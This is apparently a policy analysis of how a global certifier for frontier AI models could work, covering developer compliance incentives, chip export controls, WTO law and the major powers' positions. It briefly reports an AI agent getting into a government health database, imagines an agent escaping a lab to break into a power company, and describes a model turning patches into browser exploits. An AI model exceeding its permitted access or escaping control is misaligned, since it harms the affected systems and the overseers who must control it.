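For the most dangerous models, the accreditor could require two certifiers that use different methods. If their mistakes were independent, they would both pass an unsafe system only 0.25% of the time, but at least one would wrongly refuse a safe system almost 10% of the time. A single authority could also set up two competing teams, but they would have the same boss, who might want them to agree.

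Capture would be harder under this arrangement. A company that controlled a single authority could get its model approved directly, but one that controlled the accreditor would still have to influence the certifier, and a rigged lottery or a suspicious repeat check could expose it. New tests could also be added faster, since a certifier would not have to wait for a board of states to vote.

Mutual recognition would not remove the problem of concentrated power if certifiers had to honour one another's refusals. As with a shared list of refused users, one certifier's mistake could shut a developer out everywhere until the developer won an appeal. Letting developers try again elsewhere would protect them better, but it would bring back certificate shopping. For frontier models, making refusals binding everywhere is justified because a wrongful refusal can be reversed, while a published model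 can't be recalled.

A single certifier would still have one real advantage, since it could put all the scarce evaluators in one team. If five certifiers split the 170 evaluators in the earlier estimate evenly, each would have only 34. Two or three certifiers would probably be better than five, and certainly better than 20.

The lottery would also have to protect national secrets. It is very unlikely that the American government would let it assign OpenAI to a Chinese certifier, or that the Chinese government would let it assign DeepSeek to an American one. At first, each group of countries that trust one another would have to run its own lottery. The groups could still accept each other's results on narrow tests they had designed together, much as members of the Common Criteria arrangement have done since 2014.

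## What could make developers comply with a global certifier

A lottery for assigning certifiers works only if developers have a reason to enter it. A developer that cares only about money will seek a certificate when

C < p × F + V

C is the cost of certification, including the profit the developer loses while it waits. p is the chance that someone catches the developer operating without a certificate, and F is the fine it would then actually pay. V is the profit from the markets it would lose. The table applies this to one model over the time it is on sale, with invented numbers in millions of dollars.

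| | Large US developer | Developer selling only at home, in a non-member country | Non-commercial group giving its model away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Profit lost to delay | 300 | 30 | 0 |
| **Cost of certifying (C)** | **305** | **35** | **0.5** |
| Chance of detection (p) | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Fine it would pay (F) | 500 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Profit from lost markets (V) | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
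| **Cost of going without** | **3,450** | **0** | **0.1** |

The large developer would seek certification even if nobody fined it. The developer that sells only at home has no reason to, because member governments cannot fine it or take away its customers. If its own government joined, imposed a $50 million fine and closed a home market worth $300 million, the cost of going without certification would rise from zero to $345 million.

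The non-commercial group has modified an existing open-weight model and has $200,000 in the bank. Raising the fine to $1 billion would change nothing, because the group cannot pay more than it has. Free audits would work better if the group expects to pass, since even a small chance of losing $200,000 would then outweigh the cost of applying. If it expects to fail, applying would also mean giving up the release, and people who believe that powerful AI should be free to everyone may refuse to do that whatever the fine.

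### Customers and public buyers

Governments with large markets can bar uncertified developers, or all AI from uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims. The members would need to control only part of the world market. Even without a fine, the large developer in the table would certify as long as access to their markets was worth more than $305 million to it, about a tenth of the profit shown.

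A member's threat to block an uncertified model is less credible when its hospitals and banks depend on that model. The block is also less effective when customers can reach the model through a foreign reseller.

Governments can also refuse to buy uncertified AI. Public purchasing is roughly 13% of GDP in rich countries, and a health ministry can often require a certificate in its contracts without a new law. American agencies already require the cloud services they use to have a security authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP. But a company can certify a separate government edition and leave its ordinary product uncertified. Government sales may also be too small to justify the cost of certifying. If governments accounted for 5% of the large developer's $3 billion in sales, those sales would be worth $150 million, about half that cost.

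### Chips and cloud computing

Restricting access to chips could put pressure even on a developer with no foreign customers. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print their finest circuits. The United States has the most control over this supply because it claims authority over many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The largest developers could hardly hide their chip purchases or find substitutes. Anthropic, for example, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page.

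Until recently, a Chinese company that could not import restricted chips could rent them in a data centre in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to close that route, effective 19 November (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo.

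The limit equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip of 2023, and is close to the 1,000-chip threshold in the licensing sketch by Trager and colleagues. The rule adds together data centres that work as a single system, so a customer cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work between them. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

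A global authority could use much the same rule as the American one, with "uncertified" in place of "Chinese". Private companies might go further than the rule required, as banks do with countries on FATF's grey list. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that within weeks of the American rule, Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had paused loans for related data centres.

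In the same article, staff at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculate that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China despite the earlier controls. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is roughly 750,000 to a million chips.

Part of the evidence for smuggling comes from public trade statistics. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia still appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan. By value, China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending. The servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues put the visible trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. The exact amount is uncertain because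 the customs category includes legal servers and the 1.5-gigawatt total relies partly on private data that SemiAnalysis sells, but the high prices are difficult to explain without smuggling.

Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A government whose companies profit from such leaks has a reason not to look for them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that the US Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations on its trade blacklist only in November 2026.

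### Chips made in China

Refusing to sell chips to a country gives it a reason to make its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export controls (*Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China*, 2026). By the time President Trump allowed sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's advanced chips, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

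Those suppliers are still far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest.

Rhodium Group modelled the ratio of the United States' computing power to that of Chinese companies under two American policies. Under the looser policy, Chinese companies could rent chips through American cloud providers. Under the stricter one, the United States would stop smuggling and remote access and withdraw its licences for H200 sales.

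| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

By 2030, the effect of chip controls will depend at least as much on Chinese factories as on American policy. Even a 17-fold chip gap would not keep China from building powerful models, because it could concentrate its chips on a few training runs. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts China's possible lag at up to nine months. Chip controls can therefore delay an uncertified developer that has its government's support, but probably can't stop it.

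### Lawsuits and insurance

Legislatures can make going without a certificate more expensive by letting victims sue uncertified developers. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules are due to cover software, including AI. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can sue its EU importer or representative. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so they would not cover the non-commercial group in the table.

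A developer also cannot pay more in a lawsuit than it owns. A company with $1 billion that causes $100 billion of harm pays at most $1 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for catastrophes.

Compulsory insurance could help make developers comply. Under an international treaty on oil spills, a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must have proof of insurance, and member countries must enforce this at their ports. Governments could similarly forbid cloud companies to host a powerful model without insurance, and insurers would probably ask developers for a certificate. Insurers would also probably cap their cover far below the cost of a catastrophe. The tanker rules have gaps too, because some ships that evade sanctions sail with doubtful insurance.

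### Models that nobody can recall

Fines and bans work on a developer that still has something to lose, but they have no effect on an open-weight model after its release, because people who have downloaded it no longer need the developer. Those people can also remove the model's safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. The gap is wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months in October, and AISI estimated four to seven months in August. In 2025, Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year.

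A model that is half a year behind can still be dangerous. The best open-weight model for hacking is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Epoch AI's researchers gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

A certifier would therefore have to act before publication. Governments could make it illegal to publish a powerful model without a certificate, and order hosting sites such as Hugging Face to refuse uncertified files. This would restrain companies with assets and a reputation to lose, but an anonymous group could still publish through a file-sharing network. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so the Chinese government would have to enforce the rule against them.

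The lag between closed and downloadable models gives defenders some time. If a certifier found that a closed model could break into power-station controllers, operators would have perhaps half a year to repair them before anyone could download the same ability. A review that kept the model from those operators for 30 days would waste some of that time.

### More developers every year

Older capabilities also keep getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), gives this as about 47% a quarter. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a smaller fall of 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for about a factor of three. At the 13-fold rate, the $1,000 Firefox attack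 would cost $77 after a year and $6 after two.

These are the costs of running models, not training them. Suppose training a model to a given level becomes three times cheaper each year, and three times as many organisations can then afford it. The number of developers able to reach today's frontier would grow from about 30 to 90 after one year, 270 after two and 810 after three. If training costs fell 13-fold a year instead, there would be more than 5,000 after two years.

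Cheaper chips would also bring more developers above a fixed computing threshold, while better algorithms would allow dangerous models to be trained below it. If the computing needed to train a dangerous skill is 3 × 10^25 operations today and falls by two-thirds a year, it will drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 soon after the first year.

A certifier could keep the number of applicants manageable by raising its capability threshold every year to follow the frontier. Other defences, such as faster software patching and screening by companies that make DNA to order, would then have to handle the risks from older capabilities. If the threshold stayed at today's level, the certifier would soon have hundreds of developers to certify, many of them too small to care about foreign markets.

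### Whether a ban would be lawful

Whether a ban on uncertified AI would survive a challenge at the WTO depends partly on which agreement applies. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade cover goods, such as a phone with a model inside. A chatbot on a foreign server is more naturally a service. The General Agreement on Trade in Services requires a country to open its market only in the sectors it has listed. Trager and colleagues assume that trade law covers AI, but acknowledge that this is debatable.

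The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade allows rules that protect safety or national security, as long as they restrict trade no more than necessary. It presumes that a safety rule meets this test if it follows a relevant international standard. Trager and colleagues think that a standard from their proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) would qualify. A standard set by a small group of countries might not qualify. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to recognise an organisation as an international standard-setter because it was not open to every WTO member.

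The closest precedent for certifying countries is a trade dispute about shrimp. The United States banned shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body accepted the ban's purpose but ruled that the United States had applied it unfairly, partly because it excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets in the waters of uncertified countries. The United States made the scheme more flexible, and the revised version survived a challenge in 2001.

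A careful AI developer in an uncertified country would be in the same position as those boats. The ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would be easier to defend if that developer could apply for its own certificate, which gives a global authority that certifies companies a legal advantage here over one that certifies countries.

A ban on services must also treat domestic and foreign companies alike. The United States barred foreign gambling websites, but in 2005 it failed to convince the WTO's Appellate Body that its laws also stopped American companies from taking bets on horse races online. A government that bans uncertified foreign chatbots should therefore expect to have to ban uncertified domestic ones too.

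Governments could invoke national security instead. The agreements on goods and services let a country take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain situations, such as supplying armed forces or an emergency in international relations. WTO panels have insisted on judging whether such an emergency exists. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's claim over its conflict with Ukraine, but in 2022 others rejected American claims about steel and aluminium. A general fear of advanced AI might not be enough, but a binding UN Security Council resolution would be, because the exception also covers duties under the UN Charter.

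A government planning a ban has more reason to worry about retaliation than about losing a WTO case, which may not matter much in practice. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country can often block a ruling by appealing it. The EU, China and others have agreed on a substitute for the appeals process, but the United States has not. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in 2022, and the United States still enforces them.

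### Which developers a certifier could bind

A certifier backed by the United States and other large markets could make the big commercial developers comply, because they need customers and chips. That leverage could last into the 2030s if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but it would be much weaker by 2030 if production grows quickly. The certifier could not make Chinese developers that sell at home comply unless Beijing joined, and it could do little about anonymous groups.

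A global certifier would control any particular capability only briefly. At current rates, an open-weight model would match a certified one after four to seven months, and a similarly capable model might run on a home computer within about a year.

Without the United States, the certifier would lose most of its control over chips and its legal power over the leading developers. Taiwan or the Netherlands could also undermine the chip controls by refusing to enforce them. Without China, the certifier could still inspect most of the world's best models, but Chinese companies could publish models with similar abilities a few months later.

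## Whether the major powers would accept a global authority

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had offered to let an international body license or inspect its AI companies. Many smaller countries want some kind of international oversight, but the statements their leaders have signed commit them to very little.

### The September call

On 21 September 2026, a group of national leaders published a joint statement, reproduced in full in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders asked companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification" and bring states together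 when AI crosses capability thresholds.

A government can explore an institution for years without creating one. The statement also doesn't mention certificates or licences, and a body that "enables" verification might only supply methods to national regulators.

Early counts of the signatories differ. The Finnish text has 22 names, including Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the other 21 names represent 20 countries. Stanciuc reported 21 countries a day later, perhaps by counting Finland twice. The statement remained open to other leaders, so the list may have grown.

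The 20 countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The Netherlands also signed, which matters because ASML makes its chip-making machines there. But the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

### The Security Council meeting

France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September for its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of the 194 speeches in that autumn's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five four years earlier. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

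Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI "or to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation.

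China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation and equal attention to development and safety, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Russia's representative wanted each state to decide its own controls and any dialogue between governments to proceed by consensus. France's foreign minister, who chaired the meeting, urged countries to write common rules within the UN and establish a global mechanism for governing AI.

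The United States and Russia can both veto UN Security Council resolutions, so the Council is very unlikely to create a global authority. It is also unlikely to pass the binding resolution that would protect a trade ban on uncertified AI from challenge at the WTO. No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly cannot force a country to admit inspectors.

The company executives at the meeting asked for less than a global licence. Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reporting, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered threats. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Amodei also asked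 for common testing standards and for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models.

These requests are more realistic than a licence because governments could agree to them separately. The ban on biological weapons would be the easiest to sign, since an international treaty already prohibits the weapons themselves. Verification would be much harder, because a government would have to let outsiders examine its developers' models.

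### What Washington has refused, and what it has signed

The United States has long refused to accept a global authority over AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios said at a summit in New Delhi in February, as quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* gives two reasons for this position: the administration wants other countries to adopt American technology and standards, and it has doubted that AI poses risks large enough to need global rules. Kratsios told the Security Council in 2025 that existential risk was an "ideological fixation".

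The second reason has probably weakened since then. At a Washington summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. They also agreed on a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both official announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence", the president's preferred name, and the Chinese call it AI.

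The channel could be very useful. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could quickly explain that the break-in was an accident. But each government would decide for itself what to report, and neither would have to let the other check its reports.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*).

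Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The rule is sensible but requires little of either side, since most generals presumably want to keep that decision for themselves. Outsiders also could not easily tell whether a general had made the decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation.

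China's position is harder to judge. As long as the United States is certain to refuse, China can call for cooperation without having to decide whether to let foreign examiners into a Chinese developer's offices. Nobody will know what it would decide until the United States makes a serious offer.

### The Paris declaration

Six governments signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November that went further than the September call on some points. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had signed the September call. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral AI, along with four civil society organisations. The list did not include Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company. The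 declaration remained open to other signatories.

The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards and tools. They also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. This would make it easier to compare results from different laboratories, as every certifier must.

But national governments would keep the power to enforce standards. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. They also write that no state, company or international organisation can "solely manage all these risks".

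That sentence shows that the signatories are far from proposing that one body take charge, though it leaves room for a global certifier that could test models while governments handled everything else. A framework that relies on national authorities also works poorly in a country such as the United States, which has no authority to license frontier models.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain did not sign the September call, and it had not signed the Paris declaration by the date of the published list of signatories. It wants to lead its own agreement. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September that Britain would be an honest broker of a global deal during its G20 presidency in 2027 (Stanciuc (2026), *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The next day, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global safety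 standards.

Burnham gave more detail on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a proposed "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Humans must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must be a force for good and stay out of bad actors' hands.

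The third guardrail is the closest to certification. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggests that the experts could work inside the AI companies, as METR's staff already do at Anthropic. He does not say who would choose them or what would happen if they found a problem. Britain also offered other countries the use of its testing institute, AISI, which could give smaller governments some of the expertise they lack without the need for a new organisation.

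AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The British government plans to announce its full priorities only afterwards, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The G20 is a good place to negotiate because the United States, China, the EU, India and Russia are all members. But it works by consensus, has no permanent staff and cannot inspect anyone. A compact they would all sign in 2027 would probably contain broad principles and perhaps an incident-reporting system.

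The table summarises these public positions.

| | What it has supported | What it has refused or left open |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An incident channel and dialogue with China; undefined "minimum guardrails" | Rejects global governance of AI |
| China | The same channel and dialogue; more international cooperation | Whether foreign examiners could inspect its developers |
| Russia | Talks between governments, by consensus | Wants controls set nationally |
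| Britain | Global standards and independent checks | Who would do the checking, and with what powers |
| France | A global mechanism within the UN; the Paris declaration | What powers the mechanism would have |
| European Commission | Exploring an international institution | How it would fit with the EU's own AI Act |

Of the major powers, the EU would probably find it easiest to work with a global authority, because its AI Office already has legal powers over frontier developers that sell in Europe. The EU could recognise the authority's test results and still make its own decisions, but it would have much more trouble accepting a certificate that overrode its law.

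### The bodies that already exist

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel summarises research, much as the UN's climate panel does, and cannot tell a government or company what to do. The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the appointments.

Its companion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva in July 2026 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). It gives every UN member a chance to speak. Secretary-General António Guterres wants states to use the dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for frontier models and common methods of evaluating them. He also wants them to work towards "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026), which the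 UN does not have now.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. China wanted it to coordinate countries' strategies, rules and technical standards and to help developing countries benefit from AI. As China first described it, the organisation would have no power to certify developers or enter their premises. It could become popular with governments that want cheap models and training more than inspections.

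The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government institutes such as AISI. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, and its founding members included the United States but not China. Its members have run joint tests and compared their methods, which makes it the most useful starting point for a shared certifier. However, it cannot require developers to submit models, and it does not issue certificates.

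So none of these bodies has the power to certify anyone. Turning one into a global authority would require nearly as much consent as creating a new authority.

### Why the leading countries refuse

The country in the lead has the most to lose from inspections. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China, and inspectors leak techniques worth two months of progress from each country to the other. China would cut the American lead to seven months, while American developers would mostly learn things they already knew. The United States would therefore bear nearly all the loss from an arrangement meant to treat both sides equally.

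Bessent believes that keeping America's lead in AI is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. On that view, a global authority that slowed American companies would make the United States less safe. The argument is weaker if the main danger is an accident at an American company, because a longer lead would not prevent one.

Military use makes secrecy even more important. An examiner who learned which software flaws a frontier model had found would know which systems an army could use the model to attack.

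Governments also have good reason to distrust inspectors. In 1999, American newspapers cited officials as saying that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Chinese officials who remember this would be reluctant to admit a team that included Americans, and American officials would worry just as much about a team that included Chinese staff.

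Domestic politics adds to these problems. An American treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and a president can usually abandon an agreement made without the Senate. Trump opposes strong AI rules even at home. The Chinese government tests chatbots for political content, so it would be unlikely to accept an international standard that protected users' freedom of expression. The authority could avoid that dispute by certifying only protection against a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of control of AI.

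### When rivals have let inspectors in

Rivals that distrusted each other have accepted intrusive inspections before. After decades of rejecting on-site inspections as a cover for spying, the Soviet Union agreed to them in the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. Soviet inspectors monitored the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Utah, and American inspectors did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk. When Moscow became willing to accept more intrusive inspections, Washington reduced its demands because it didn't want Soviet inspectors in other American plants.

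Each side could inspect the other directly, so neither had to trust an international staff. Inspectors also looked for large missiles, which they could recognise without learning how everything in the factory worked. American and Chinese teams could similarly count chips in each other's data centres, but testing the models would reveal much more.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for a global authority. Since 1997 international inspectors have visited private chemical plants in the United States and China. Companies can protect trade secrets by covering equipment or limiting where inspectors go, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. American law also lets the president refuse a surprise "challenge inspection" on national security grounds, and the Senate required that samples stay in the country. The United States joined with these protections and would probably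 demand similar ones for AI.

Trade also helped bring the United States into the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and American chemical companies supported joining partly because they feared losing exports. American AI companies might lobby for a global authority for the same reason if enough foreign markets required its certificate.

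The treaty banning biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for it, arguing that inspections would endanger biodefence and company secrets and still fail to catch cheats, because the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. AI resembles biology more than missiles in this respect. A model that can repair software can also attack it, and an inspector may not be able to tell from the equipment which use its owner intends.

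These cases suggest that the major powers accept inspections when they fear what the other side is hiding, can protect most of their own secrets, and believe that inspectors would catch serious cheating. The first condition increasingly holds for AI. Harack and colleagues propose verification methods that could eventually satisfy the other two, but they expect this to take about five years of serious work.

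### Starting without one or both powers

A coalition could begin before then. The 20 countries that signed the September call, together with the rest of the EU, produce about a quarter of the world's economic output. If the large American developer in the earlier enforcement example earned its $3 billion in profit in proportion to output, about $750 million would come from these countries. If they all required a certificate, the profit from their markets would be more than twice the $305 million cost of certification. Adding Britain and Japan would make the coalition stronger.

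The main obstacle would be the American government. It has already barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and it might also stop a company from showing a model to foreign examiners. It could retaliate against the coalition's exports too. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. If such tariffs hit industries unrelated to AI, companies in those industries, such as German car makers, might lobby their governments to drop the certificate.

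Some international agreements and institutions have started without all the major powers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 without France and China, which both joined in 1992, but the United States and the Soviet Union had supported it from the start. The International Criminal Court opened in 2002 without the United States, China or Russia. It still operates, but it has little power over those countries, and the United States has imposed sanctions on its officials. An AI certification authority that started without them could face similar problems.

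A coalition without either power should therefore begin with work that the United States has little reason to punish. Its members could develop tests together, accept one another's results, and share incident reports. They could also write the same testing requirements into government contracts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft would find these requirements awkward to refuse because they have already signed up to common evaluation in Paris. If the tests proved reliable, members could later make them a condition of selling the most capable models.

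The United States or China might join later, but each might instead lead its own group. The two groups could then use rival American and Chinese certificates to win customers, with each side calling the other's models unsafe.

The Center on International Cooperation sees AI governance developing through coalitions of like-minded states, the narrow US–China deal and the UN, and suggests that these efforts might eventually converge at the UN. They are more likely to be compatible if the coalition publishes its methods and lets Chinese scientists criticise them from the start, which it can do without revealing any company's secrets.

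### What would show a change of mind

Another summit statement would be weak evidence of a change, because governments can sign one without giving anything up. A report through the US–China channel that embarrassed the government that sent it would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the government valued the arrangement enough to accept the embarrassment. For example, Washington might disclose a break-in at a Chinese company by an American agent before the company discovered it.

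The next step could be a joint test in which American and Chinese evaluators examine the same open-weight model, which would expose few secrets, and publish their results side by side. If they later let each other watch tests of a closed model, even a retired one, a shared certifier would become considerably more likely.

The Miami summit may give an early indication of whether the major powers would accept a global authority. If the United States accepts a reference to independent checks on developers in the G20's final text, Britain will be able to build on it in 2027. A Manchester Compact with a budget, a staff and a right to examine models would be a much bigger change than one that only set out principles.

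Another sign of willingness would be a US law creating a federal regulator with power to examine frontier models. Other countries could recognise that regulator, and Congress could authorise it to share results with them. In China, a comparable sign would be permission for a foreign evaluator to test a leading developer's unreleased model.

A serious accident could change minds faster than negotiation, though not necessarily in favour of an international body. If people blamed a foreign company, their government might close its market and classify its own research. Both powers would have a much better reason to let inspectors in if they suffered the same kind of failure and each believed that the other had not caused it deliberately.
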